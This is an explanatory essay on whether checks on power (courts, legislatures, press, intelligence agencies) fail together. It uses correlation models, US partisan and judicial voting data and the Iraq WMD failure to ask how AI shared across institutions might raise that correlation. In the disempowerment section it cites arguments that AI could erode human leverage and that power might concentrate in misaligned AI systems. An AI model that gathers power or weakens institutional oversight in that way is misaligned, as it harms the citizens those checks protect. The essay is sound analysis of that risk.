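# Does AI Make Society's Checks on Power Fail Together More Than They Already Do?

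## What does it mean for checks on power to fail together?

Modern states divide power among institutions that can catch one another's abuses and errors. A court can strike down a minister's order, a legislature can refuse to fund it, and a newspaper can print the memo behind it. Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that these institutions will come to rely on a few similar AI systems and will then miss the same abuse at the same time. Sceptics answer that institutions already fail together, because judges, legislators and editors join the same parties, trust the same sources and fear the same people. Both sides may be right. They disagree over how much AI adds to this existing problem and whether it gives the problem new features.

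A check is an institution that can expose, block or punish another institution's misuse of power or serious error. Joint failure happens when all the checks on a given matter fail at the same time. If the press misses a bribe and the auditor finds it, one check has failed but the system has still worked. Checks can fail together even if nobody abolishes them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), a formal model of what can happen when an autocrat takes office, defines democratic failure as a state in which elections may continue but oversight bodies no longer reliably invalidate, deter or remedy what the executive does.

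### Why several checks protect better than one

If four checks each miss one abuse in ten, and their misses are independent, one abuse in ten thousand will get past all four. Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration, used this arithmetic to defend duplication in government. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), he credits the mathematician John von Neumann with proving that the chance of failure falls exponentially as redundant parts are added, so a few spares make a system much more reliable.

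This arithmetic holds only if the checks' failures have nothing to do with one another. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman writes that extra safeguards help only when they are independent, and that they seldom are. He was recommending *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article by the political scientist Scott Sagan on the rush to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less safe. One cause could disable several guards at once, guards might slacken if they counted on the others, and managers might take more risks if they felt protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about a single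 cause disabling several guards. Slackening matters for constitutions too, since a legislator who expects the courts to stop an unlawful order has less reason to vote against it.

Engineers call the first of Sagan's problems common cause failure, which specialists at the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, define as multiple component failures from shared root causes. For political institutions, a common cause could be a party, a false source or a software update that makes several checks fail at once. The correlation between two checks measures how much more often they fail together than they would if their failures were unrelated. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if neither check ever fails without the other.

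### Where the correlation comes from

Checks can fail together when they rely on the same information. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) recounts how Tang emperors put palace eunuchs in charge of document traffic because they wanted military orders to travel faster than the regular bureaucracy allowed. The eunuchs began as messengers but came to decide which reports went forward and which waited, and so which problems the court treated as urgent. Everyone who relies on such a channel can miss the same abuse, even if they reason perfectly.

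Checks can also fail together because the people who run them share a fear or an incentive. Niu also describes a loyalty test in which Zhao Gao, chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials kept silent, some agreed with him and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. The officials had the right information and drew the right conclusion, but the court still lost its ability to correct the chancellor. Party loyalty can have a similar effect with milder penalties.

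The remaining source is a shared way of reasoning. Several people can look at good evidence, without fear, and make the same mistake because they learned to think from the same teachers or consult the same adviser. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, raises this worry about AI. It warns that when many people rely on a few similarly tuned models, public agreement may come to rest less on shared evidence and more on the models' shared assumptions.

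The remedy depends on why the checks fail together. Better documents would have helped a Tang minister but not a Qin official, who already knew the animal was a deer. Ending the threats would have freed the Qin official to say so. Neither remedy corrects a shared habit of reasoning, and only someone who reasons differently will find the error. To find shared weaknesses before anything breaks, analysts at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, put components into one risk group when they have the same mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. By that rule, an agency, a court and a newsroom that buy their AI research assistant from one supplier would belong in one group. This means they could fail together, but it doesn't establish how often they would.

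### A simple model, with numbers

Let there be *k* checks, each of which fails on a given matter with probability *p*. With probability *r* all the checks share a single draw, so that whatever happens to one happens to all. Otherwise each draws for itself. Then

joint failure = r·p + (1 − r)·p^k

In this model, any two checks both fail with probability r·p + (1 − r)·p², where the first term is the common cause and the second is coincidence. If the checks failed independently, the probability would be p², which is lower by r·p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is the variance of a single check's failure, *r* is exactly the correlation between any two checks.

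The table shows the chance that four checks all fail when each fails one time in ten. It also includes a second model, discussed below.

| Correlation | Failure rate of each check | All four fail: one shared draw | All four fail: graded difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

In the shared-draw column, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.3 multiplies the risk of joint failure by 300, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 only doubles it. This supports the sceptic's point that if parties, shared sources and fear have already raised the correlation among human checks to 0.3, most of the protection that four separate institutions could have given was lost before any AI arrived. Adding a fifth institution would not restore it, because the probability of joint failure can never fall below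 r·p however many checks one adds, and at a correlation of 0.3 four checks are already practically at that minimum.

The sceptic's case looks somewhat weaker in absolute numbers than in ratios, however. Of a thousand serious abuses, unrelated checks would let through about 0.1, checks correlated at 0.3 would let through thirty, and checks correlated at 0.6 would let through sixty. The second increase only doubles the total, but it adds as many unpunished abuses as the first, so the ratio is little comfort to people who have to live under them.

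How much AI raises the risk of joint failure also depends on the human baseline, meaning the correlation among checks that people staff and advise without AI. If that correlation is 0.05 instead of 0.3, the probability of joint failure is 0.005, and a rise in the correlation to 0.6 multiplies that probability by about twelve. Neither side can settle the argument without estimating the baseline.

In the shared-draw model, the risk that all the checks fail together is roughly *r*·*p*, so it depends on each check's failure rate *p* as well as on the correlation *r*. If a change raises *r* from 0.3 to 0.6 but also halves *p* from 0.10 to 0.05, the risk stays at about 0.030. More reliable checks can therefore offset higher correlation, but the improvement needed depends on where *r* started. If *r* rose to 0.6 from 0.05 instead, each check would have to fail about twelve times less often to keep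 the risk the same.

The model is crude in a way that affects the conclusion. Its closest relative in engineering is the beta-factor model. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a help page for reliability software, explains that the beta-factor model ignores every combination except the failure of single components and the failure of the whole group. Real institutions also fail in twos and threes. The last column of the table allows for this by supposing that some abuses are harder to catch than others, so that the failure rates of all four checks rise and fall together from one abuse to the next. It uses the standard version of this approach, the beta-binomial distribution, with the same average failure rates and the same correlation between each pair of checks. Doubling the correlation now more than triples the probability of joint failure, from 0.012 to 0.041, and halving *p* no longer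 fully offsets the increase. The sceptic's claim that joint failure "only doubles" therefore depends partly on the assumption that a common cause always makes every check fail.

Both models also treat the issue as if it were picked at random, which leaves out the abuser's ability to choose it. A minister with something to hide can choose the one area where he knows the auditor and the press rely on the same bad source, so an average correlation between their failures will understate his chance of getting away with it.

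### How many opinions is a group worth?

A related formula converts a number of correlated judgements into the number of unrelated ones that would be worth as much. For *n* judgements,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · correlation)

The effective number of a set of judgements is the number of unrelated judgements whose average would have the same variance. The average of *n* unrelated judgements has one *n*th of the variance of a single judgement, and a correlation between every pair multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1) · correlation. Four judgements with a correlation of 0.3 therefore count as about 2.1 unrelated ones, and at 0.6 they count as about 1.4. A hundred judgements at 0.3 count as only about 3.3, because the effective number can't exceed one divided by the correlation.

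The formula holds if every judge is equally reliable, every pair has the same correlation, and somebody averages the results. Averaging suits a panel of forecasters better than a court and a newspaper, whose findings nobody averages and either of which may be enough if it detects the abuse. Measured by the chance that all of them miss, the four checks at 0.3 in the shared-draw model are worth about 1.5 unrelated checks, compared with the formula's 2.1. Averaging also can't remove a bias that every judge brings to every case, and the correlation doesn't reveal it. To measure a correlation, a researcher must first choose a null model, which sets how much agreement to expect from judges who share nothing, and the result can depend on that choice.

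### What AI might take away

In the most general form of the warning, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a slow loss of human influence that requires no sudden takeover or plotting machines. They argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they could not run without people. Voting and consumer choice are visible parts of this, but dependence on people's work and taxes also matters. A state that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them willing enough to cooperate. If machines do the same work more competitively, the state no longer needs those people and loses that restraint. In their example, a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

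On this account, people have been a safeguard that nobody had to design. Unlawful orders had to be carried out by officials, who might refuse, delay or leak them. No constitution needed to require human officials, because only people could do the work. Kulveit and colleagues also claim that pressure on each system spreads to the others, which makes this an argument about joint failure. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers gain money to influence the governments that could otherwise have protected those workers.

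Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give a precedent for this dependence. Political scientists have long found that states that get most of their revenue from oil, and little from broad taxation, are less accountable to their citizens. This supports the premise that governments listen to the people they need. It also supports the sceptics, because it shows that the mechanism operates without AI.

Sceptics reply that the institutions supposedly at risk already work badly. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that existing models of disempowerment assume a society that thinks clearly and institutions that function, and treat the decay of both as a later effect of reliance on AI. The post agrees that AI will do damage, but doubts that much is in working order to begin with. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports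 a blunter objection, that humanity cannot lose control it never had. The paper's own account of control offers an answer, since it holds that control comes in levels and degrees, so people who have little of it can still lose some.

Others accept the diagnosis but dispute the outcome. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another forum post, points out that human beings are selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and that an AI whose goals match ours might govern better. It still regards coups by people with powerful AI as an urgent danger. In the model's terms, this argument relies on *p* falling and does not address *r*. A reader's comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, on the forum LessWrong, grants that society's alignment with human interests has relied on human labour and thinking, but expects power to concentrate in a few people or in misaligned AI systems before humanity as a whole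 loses influence. That is hardly reassuring about courts and legislatures, which exist to prevent such concentration.

### Different in degree, different in kind

Two claims about AI are often conflated in this literature. One is that AI will strengthen the common causes of failure that already exist, which is a difference in degree. The other is that AI will make checks fail in a way that human institutions never could, which is a difference in kind. On the first claim, checks that rely on AI fail together more often than checks that people staff and advise without it. This may be true, but showing it would require comparing the same sort of check on the same sort of matter, with and without AI, under one null model. The comparison would also have to report each check's own failure rate beside the correlation, since a fall in one can mask a rise in the other.

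A higher correlation would not establish that failures under AI differ in kind, not just in degree, from those that came before. Suppose two sets of checks both have a failure correlation of 0.6. In the first set, officials stay silent out of fear, and when the tyrant dies they say aloud what they knew all along. In the second, every official has handed their judgement to the same AI system and has no private opinion to return to. The first set has better prospects of recovery, even though the correlation is the same. Establishing a difference in kind would require a mechanism with no human precedent, and an observable pattern in how failures begin, spread or end that human checks do not show.

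Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that AI can intensify inequalities of power but does not create them from scratch, which is a difference of degree. They also argue for a difference in kind. In the past, they say, power concentrated in one domain while others stayed open, so citizens who lost economic ground could still mobilise politically, whereas AI can reduce their leverage in the economy, ideology, politics and the military all at once. This simultaneity is a weaker case for a difference in kind than it seems, because the one-party states of the twentieth century controlled the economy, the press, the courts and the army together. Their point about privacy is stronger. A newspaper's rivals can see the falsehoods it prints, while a slant in an AI system reaches each user in a separate conversation, with no common forum in which to contest it. However, anyone with access can check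 a model by asking it the same question a thousand times, which nobody can do with a cabinet. Establishing a difference in kind on these grounds would require evidence that errors users share through AI stay hidden for longer than errors readers share through the press.

Another possible difference is what the decision-maker stands to lose. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that institutions can trust a human operator partly because misconduct may cost him his career, whereas an AI system has no career to lose and no prison to fear. Engineers can correct the system afterwards, but the prospect of correction does not restrain it beforehand. This does look like a difference in kind, though the fear of losing his career that deters an official from taking a bribe also makes him vulnerable to threats like Zhao Gao's.

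Steerability is one actor's ability to change how many institutions act at once with a single decision. Zhao Gao had something like it, but he had to frighten his officials one by one and in public, and some of them still said "deer" when he called the animal a horse. To show that AI differs in kind, we would want a case in which changing a single model altered what several institutions did, without a threat to anyone inside them and before anyone there noticed.

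## Do political parties already turn separate branches into one check?

James Madison expected ambition to keep the branches of the American government apart. In *The Federalist*, he argued that the people who run each department need "personal motives to resist encroachments of the others". A senator would defend the Senate's powers because they were his own. A president who overreached would then meet resistance from every institution he encroached on, whoever held office there.

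Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (Harvard Law Review, 2006) that parties made officeholders loyal to their party as well as their branch. A senator gains little by obstructing a president of the same party but a good deal by obstructing one from the other party. Drutman (2018), in *There is no separation of powers without divided government*, explains that only the president runs for office nationally, so he defines the party's brand, and members of Congress from his party suffer politically when he does. Whether Congress checks the president therefore depends on whether one party controls both (unified government) or two parties split control (divided government). Unified government has been more common since 1832, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*.

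Levinson and Pildes did not expect the courts to make up for a Congress that fails to check a president of its own party. Judges generally uphold a president's action if Congress has authorised it or at least stayed silent, and a Congress of the president's own party usually does one or the other. In 2004, for example, the Supreme Court held that the authorisation of force Congress passed in September 2001 was enough to justify military detentions. Party loyalty in Congress can therefore weaken the courts' check on the president even when the judges feel no such loyalty. Levinson and Pildes concluded that strong judicial review "may be possible only when least necessary", that is, when government is already divided.

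### Congress and presidents of its own party

As evidence, Drutman lists times when Congress did check the executive: Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying by the CIA and the FBI, the Iran-Contra hearings, and the impeachments of Andrew Johnson and Bill Clinton. All of these happened under divided government, and he doubts that any would have happened otherwise.

Drutman's list is weaker evidence than it looks. *President v. Congress* (Lowi, 1997) counts 24 years of divided government in the 30 years from 1968 to 1998, and the four items on the list other than Johnson's impeachment all fall in that period. If party control had made no difference, there would still have been a chance of about 41 per cent (0.8⁴) that all four fell in divided years. A proper test would also have to count the abuses that unified Congresses ignored, which is hard because nobody investigated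 them.

Roll calls are more informative, since members of both parties vote on the same evidence. In 1974 six of the 17 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee voted for the first article of impeachment against Richard Nixon. No House Republican voted to impeach Donald Trump in 2019, and ten did in January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol. In the Senate, one Republican of 53 voted to convict him in 2020 and seven of 50 in 2021. These are few votes on very different charges, so they suggest but don't prove that party lines have hardened. They fit the political scientist Sarah Binder's judgement, in the National Constitution Center's *Revisiting and Restoring Madison’s American Congress*, that lawmakers are now more often partisans first and legislators second. Lowi had offered a reason in the 1990s, which was that members of Congress had come to depend less on small local constituencies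 and more on national opinion and money from outside their districts.

Republicans have held the presidency and both chambers of Congress since January 2025. They will lose their Senate majority in January 2027 as a result of the midterm elections, according to *Trump-appointed judges continue to undermine fundamental rights and freedoms* (McNeil, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of those judges. The change will test whether Levinson and Pildes are right. If they are, Senate investigations of the administration should multiply within months, even though most of the senators will be the same people.

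### Judges and the presidents who appointed them

In 2025 the courts faced a unified government, the condition under which Levinson and Pildes expected least of them, but judges still blocked many of its actions. Above the Law's *Rule by Lawsuit* (2025) covers 274 challenges to executive orders that reached a clear outcome that year. Judges blocked the order or a related action, in whole or part, in 232 of them, about 85 per cent. Democratic appointees ruled against the orders about 88 per cent of the time and Republican appointees about 77 per cent. Most of these were early rulings, made before a full hearing.

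In the appeals courts, by contrast, Trump's appointees have voted 133 to 12 in his favour, while Democratic appointees have voted against his agenda 73 per cent of the time, according to The New York Times' *Trump’s ‘Superstar’ Appellate Judges Have Voted 133 to 12 in His Favor*. Klerman (2026), in *Are Trump Judges Different?*, examined votes on Trump's immigration policies between January and August 2025. In the trial and appeals courts, Trump's appointees sided with the government in 58 per cent of votes, other Republican appointees in 29 per cent and Democratic appointees in 21 per cent.

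These counts can be put on the correlation scale with one strong assumption: that the presidency alternates evenly between the parties, and that each side's judges would treat a president of their own party as Trump's or other Republican appointees treated him, and an opposing president as Democratic appointees did. If judges side with their own party's administration at rate *a* and with the other party's at rate *b*, and *m* is the average of the two, then for two judges from the same side

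correlation = ((a − b) / 2)² / (m(1 − m))

| Rulings counted | Democratic appointees siding with the administration | Republican appointees siding with it | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive orders, 2025 (Above the Law) | 12% | 23% (all) | 0.02 |
| Immigration, lower courts, 2025 (Klerman) | 21% | 58% (Trump's) | 0.14 |
| Appeals courts, 2025 (The New York Times) | 27% | 92% (Trump's) | 0.44 |

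Party alone therefore accounts for almost no correlation among judges in one sample and a lot in another. The correlation between two judges from opposite sides is the same size but negative, which benefits the public because each side is most alert when the other is most indulgent.

The figures measure votes, and a vote for the administration is a failure of the check only if the administration was breaking the law. None of the counts shows whether it was. In a Reuters tally reported in the Sunday Times' *Trump vowed to 'bring free speech back'* (2026), lower-court judges ruled against Trump's second administration in 75 of 93 First Amendment cases, and against Joe Biden's in 13 of 27. The gap could come from the judges, the conduct of the two administrations or the cases that challengers chose to bring. Republican appointees decided 10 of the 75, and higher courts have since suspended or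 overturned rulings in 15.

A few judges also account for much of the pattern in the appeals courts. According to AlterNet's *Trump-appointed judges are handing him massive wins* (2026), three judges on the District of Columbia Circuit cast 75 of the 133 favourable votes and three of the 12 unfavourable ones. Without them, 58 of the remaining 67 votes, or 87 per cent, were still favourable. Votes also do not translate directly into outcomes. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler (2026), in *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?*, studied all published opinions of the federal appeals courts. Trump's appointees cast more conservative votes individually than other Republican presidents' appointees, but three-judge panels with a Trump appointee produced no more conservative outcomes than panels with another Republican's appointee. The gap in votes was wider on panels with more Democratic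 appointees, where a lone conservative vote is least likely to change the result.

How long the effect lasts depends on why Trump's appointees vote as they do. Klerman found the difference almost entirely among judges aged 55 or younger, who sided with the government in 80 per cent of votes, against 33 per cent for their older colleagues. He suspects that the younger judges are trying to win promotion. If so, the common cause is an incentive, and it should weaken as they grow too old to promote or when another president takes office. But the evidence is thin, with only ten votes by younger judges and nine by older ones. Klerman notes that earlier researchers found a similar age gap in gun cases but none in cases about religion. Where there is no gap, shared views are a likelier explanation, and those don't weaken as a judge's chances of promotion fall.

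Walker (2025) reported in *SCOTUS Has Given Trump Favorable Rulings in 90 Percent of Cases* that the Supreme Court sided with Trump far more often than the lower courts, where judges of both parties resisted him. In 2018, Drutman asked whether anybody expected conservative justices to challenge the president who appointed them. Trump's three appointees have sometimes done so. In Klerman's sample, they voted against his immigration policies a third of the time, slightly more often than the Court's other Republican appointees, though the difference is not statistically significant.

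Levinson and Pildes underrated how slowly the courts change hands, at least as a source of resistance. A party can win the presidency and Congress in one November, but federal judges serve for life, so the courts in 2025 still reflected elections that the president's party had lost. In his first term, Trump needed four years and 54 appointments to give Republican appointees a majority on the courts of appeals, according to Brookings' *Paucity of vacancies slows Trump’s effort to reshape courts*. By October 2026 he had appointed ten more appellate judges, against Biden's 25 at the same point, according to Pew Research Center's *Pace of Trump’s Judicial Appointments Has Slowed in His Second Term* (2026). He had few seats to fill because only three appellate judges stepped down, or said they would, between the 2024 election and the end of his first year back in office, compared with 30 in the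 equivalent period under Biden.

### Dissenters, states and parliaments

Some officials do defy their own side. The Daily Beast's *New Study Shows Shocking Extent of Trump Appointees’ Loyalty* reports that Richard Leon, a judge appointed by a Republican president, struck down the Defense Secretary's attempt to censure and demote Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, over a video about military law. Political Wire's *Trump’s Own Judges Turn on Him in Blistering Rulings* (2026) relays a CNN analysis of 77 rulings in which federal judges harshly criticised the administration, and Trump had selected 11 of those judges. In Congress, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, as evidence that Levinson and Pildes had overstated their thesis in places. Specter tried to protect congressional power against a Republican president, though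 without notable success. Lone dissenters in a legislature usually seem to fail because they need a majority, while a trial judge can rule against his party without anyone's agreement, subject to appeal.

Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, objects more generally that scholars who treat competition between the two national parties as the real separation of powers underestimate the constitutional importance of conflict within each party. When a party's factions distrust one another, its members will sometimes fail separately as checks on power. Some Republicans voted to impeach or convict Trump, for example, but far fewer than a majority of the party.

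*Separation of Powers?*, a post on the blog The Constitutionalist, accepts that checking between the branches is partisan but rejects partisan checking as a substitute for Madison's design. It argues that members of Congress who call an act unconstitutional only when the other party's president commits it are not defending Congress, and that the same habit leads them to indulge the next president from their own party. On this view, partisan checking works in some years and makes things worse in others.

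Parties can separate institutions as well as join them, and in Lowi's history they once rescued the separation of powers. In the early republic, members of Congress nominated the presidential candidates and expected the House to decide many elections, so the president answered to them. Around 1830, party conventions took over nominations, electors began pledging themselves to candidates in advance, and the president gained a popular base of his own.

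In parliamentary systems, a prime minister governs because he commands a majority in the legislature, so the fusion that Levinson and Pildes regard as a defect in Washington is intended. Stephen Gardbaum argues, in an abstract reproduced on Election Law Blog, that party and electoral systems can fuse powers that a constitution separates and separate powers that it fuses. A cabinet of three parties that must face the voters separately may check itself more than an American government under one party. The human baseline therefore varies even between countries with similar-looking constitutions, and American figures don't transfer to other countries.

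Under federalism, a party that has lost all power in the national capital can still oppose the president through the states it governs, which have their own lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Mark on Ninth Circuit Tested as Challenges Progress* describes West Coast states challenging Trump's policies in their home districts, where most of the judges are Democratic appointees. This is a real check, but it follows party lines, because states governed by the president's party have less reason to sue him.

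### Two blocs, and a cause that reaches both

How much this alignment weakens the checks depends on which ones tend to fail together. Suppose four checks each fail on one matter in ten. Two align with each party, forming two blocs. Checks in the same bloc always fail together, and the blocs fail independently. Of the six pairs of checks, two have a correlation of 1 and four have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.33. All four checks fail only if both blocs do, with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

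The shared-draw model gives a very different result for the same average correlation. If every pair of checks has a correlation of 0.33, all four fail together about 3.3 per cent of the time. Partisanship makes that less likely than a shared draw does, because it correlates only the checks within a bloc.

Now add a cause common to all four checks with weight 0.1, so that on one matter in ten a single draw decides for everybody. Joint failure becomes

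0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019

When the correlation between checks in different blocs rises from 0 to 0.1, the average over all six pairs rises only from 0.33 to 0.40, but the probability of joint failure almost doubles.

| Four checks, each failing one time in ten | Average correlation | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocs of two | 0.33 | 1.0% |
| Three in one bloc, one in the other | 0.50 | 1.0% |
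| Two blocs of two, plus a common cause of weight 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.9% |
| Every pair equally correlated | 0.33 | 3.3% |
| One bloc of four | 1.00 | 10% |

When a party captures a third check, the average correlation rises to 0.50, but joint failure doesn't become more likely as long as the remaining check can act alone. When the party captures the fourth, joint failure becomes ten times as likely. This illustrates Levinson and Pildes's argument and explains why they proposed giving the minority party subpoena power and similar oversight tools during unified government. Giving the opposition access to documents does more to prevent joint failure than adding any number of checks that the majority controls.

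Some remedies need the support of both party blocs, which makes them more likely to fail. If two independent blocs each fail 10 per cent of the time, a remedy that needs both fails 19 per cent of the time. In 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Trump, ten short of the two-thirds the constitution requires. An opposing bloc can expose an abuse, and a judge can sometimes stop it, but removing the person responsible usually takes votes from his own party.

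Causes that cross party lines could make checks fail together long before AI. Lowi thought that two parties with a secure share of power come to resemble two firms that dominate a market. They know each other's interests well enough to cooperate without conspiring, and both want to keep new competitors out. An abuse that suits both parties can get past every check that either controls.

The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose the correlation between failures is 0.5 inside each bloc, instead of the 1 that the strict model assumes, and zero between blocs. Joint failure is then 0.3 per cent. If Republican officials all adopt one AI system and Democratic officials another, and the correlation inside each bloc rises to 1, joint failure rises to 1 per cent and the average correlation rises by 0.17. In the original two-bloc example, a system that both sides use, with a weight of only 0.1, adds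 slightly more joint failure than that but raises the average correlation by only 0.07. A researcher who measured only the average would wrongly conclude that the first change adds more joint failure. Researchers need to measure how often AI leads a Republican judge and a Democratic one, or the newspapers their parties read, to miss the same thing.

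## Why did intelligence agencies, Congress and the press all get Iraq's weapons wrong?

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had biological weapons, probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Congress authorised a war that month. Newspapers and television networks carried the claims, and the British government had just published a similar case. American and British troops invaded in March 2003 but found no such stockpiles or nuclear programme.

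Party loyalty can't explain this failure. Democrats held the Senate by one seat in October 2002, so the government was divided, and Levinson and Pildes would have expected Congress to resist the president. Whatever caused the failure affected both parties, the press and a foreign government. The cause is unusually easy to find because several inquiries later had access to the secret record. The fullest account came from the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. In their *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), its members told George W. Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons. Iraq is famous because every check failed, so it can show how checks fail together but not how often they do.

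### What each check did

A National Intelligence Estimate is the agencies' joint written judgement on a question, and it normally takes several months. In September 2002 a senator asked for one on Iraq within three weeks, so the agencies had to settle their differences in one long meeting. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, the analysts began with the country's history of using chemical weapons, hiding a nuclear programme and failing to account for old stocks. They reasonably guessed that Iraq still had such weapons, but over time they came to treat the guess as a fact that others would have to disprove.

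Nobody had seen a stockpile, and the analysts did not make plain to their readers that the figure of up to 500 tonnes came mainly from gaps in Iraq's accounts and from estimates of what its factories could produce. They also did not mention that they leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever Iraq had. They admitted that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the 1991 Gulf War, but only on page 13, after twice stating that Iraq was rebuilding it.

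Few members of Congress read the full intelligence estimate. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond its five-page summary. The House of Representatives authorised force by 296 votes to 133 and the Senate by 77 to 23. House Democrats voted 126 to 81 against, but Democratic senators voted 29 to 21 in favour. Some of those in favour said they wanted to strengthen the president's hand at the United Nations, so their votes did not simply reflect a belief that Iraq had the weapons. Five of the nine Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who had the best access to classified evidence, voted against the resolution, compared with 16 of the other 41 Democratic senators. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that the case looked weaker to senators who could see more of the evidence.

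Television mostly passed on the official view. Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino examined all 1,434 evening news stories about Iraq that ABC, CBS and NBC broadcast between August 2002 and the invasion. In *Whose Views Made the News?* (2010), they report that the networks quoted administration officials most often, while opposition Democrats and anti-war groups were "barely audible". FAIR, a left-leaning media-monitoring group, counted the 393 people who appeared on camera in Iraq stories on those networks and PBS during two weeks in early 2003. Of the 267 Americans, 199 were current or former officials, and only one official, Senator Edward Kennedy, expressed doubts about going to war. Three of the 393 belonged to anti-war groups. FAIR's two weeks included Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, which would have raised the share of officials in any case, but the eight-month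 study, which doesn't have that problem, also found that administration officials were quoted most often.

Newspapers and magazines had a similar weakness. Moeller (2004), in *Media Coverage of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, studied eleven American and British outlets over three three-week periods, one in October 2002. Many stories repeated the administration's account with little scrutiny, and few offered an alternative. She blames journalistic convention more than political bias. Reporters learn to open a news story with the most important person's words, which puts the president at the top and his critics further down, where fewer people read.

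The press could also appear to independently confirm government claims that it had got from officials. On 8 September 2002 The New York Times reported, citing officials, that Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the story on television the same morning.

Later that month the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq could use some of its chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Lord Butler's official review (July 2004) found that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the intelligence and left out warnings about how thin it was. British assessors were more careful about the tubes than most of their American counterparts. They thought Iraq could adapt the tubes for enrichment but noted that they had no definite evidence it meant to.

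### One informant, a hundred reports

The most alarming claim about biological weapons was that Iraq made them in mobile factories. Nearly all the evidence came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. He spoke to a foreign intelligence service, which passed its notes to the Pentagon's human intelligence service but would not let Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon service circulated almost a hundred reports based on his account. He had invented his story, probably to win asylum.

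Three other sources seemed to support him, with one report each. The Pentagon service had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled his report, and analysts used it in the October estimate, as did Powell at the United Nations. Another source took back his story after the invasion. The estimate cited multiple sources, so its readers had reason to think the evidence was broad. A hundred reports from one man count as one under the formula for the effective number of independent judgements, because if he is lying, they are all false.

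Several people could have caught Curveball's false claims, but each had some reason to think that somebody else was responsible. The WMD Commission found that the Pentagon service saw its job as only passing on his reports and left analysts to judge whether he was truthful. The analysts could judge only whether his story was technically plausible and fit what they already believed, and it met both tests. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign intelligence service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was mentally unstable and might be making things up. The division chief passed this on but did not think it mattered much, because he assumed that other evidence supported the claim. Scott Sagan describes guards who slacken in the same way when they count on one another.

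The doubts never reached Powell, who spent several days before his speech trying to remove questionable material. The division chief told the commission that he had warned the CIA's director and deputy director, but both denied it. Whoever is right, the objections grew milder each time somebody wrote them down or passed them up a level.

### Tubes, trucks and the lesson of 1991

The nuclear claim rested mainly on the tubes, and this time American experts had samples to test. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear specialists, thought Iraq more likely wanted them for rockets, and it was right. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

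The CIA's confidence grew because the army's experts on conventional weapons told it that the tubes were poor material for rockets. This looked like an independent opinion from the best-qualified people. But the analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rockets, even though the Department of Energy had published them a year earlier. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the CIA refused, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

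An earlier mistake in the opposite direction lay behind both of these. In 1990 the agencies had expected Iraq to need most of the decade to build a nuclear weapon, and after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. They concluded that Iraq was good at hiding things. By 2002 many analysts treated evidence against a weapons programme as evidence of a cover-up. When satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that Curveball's mobile factories supposedly used, analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. The CIA told one senior official that "years of fruitless searches" by inspectors showed how well Iraq had hidden the factories. A search can't test whether weapons exist if finding them and failing to find them both count as confirmation. Butler found British assessors making the same overcorrection for past errors, which suggests that a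 shared memory can lead separate institutions to the same mistake even when they don't share a source.

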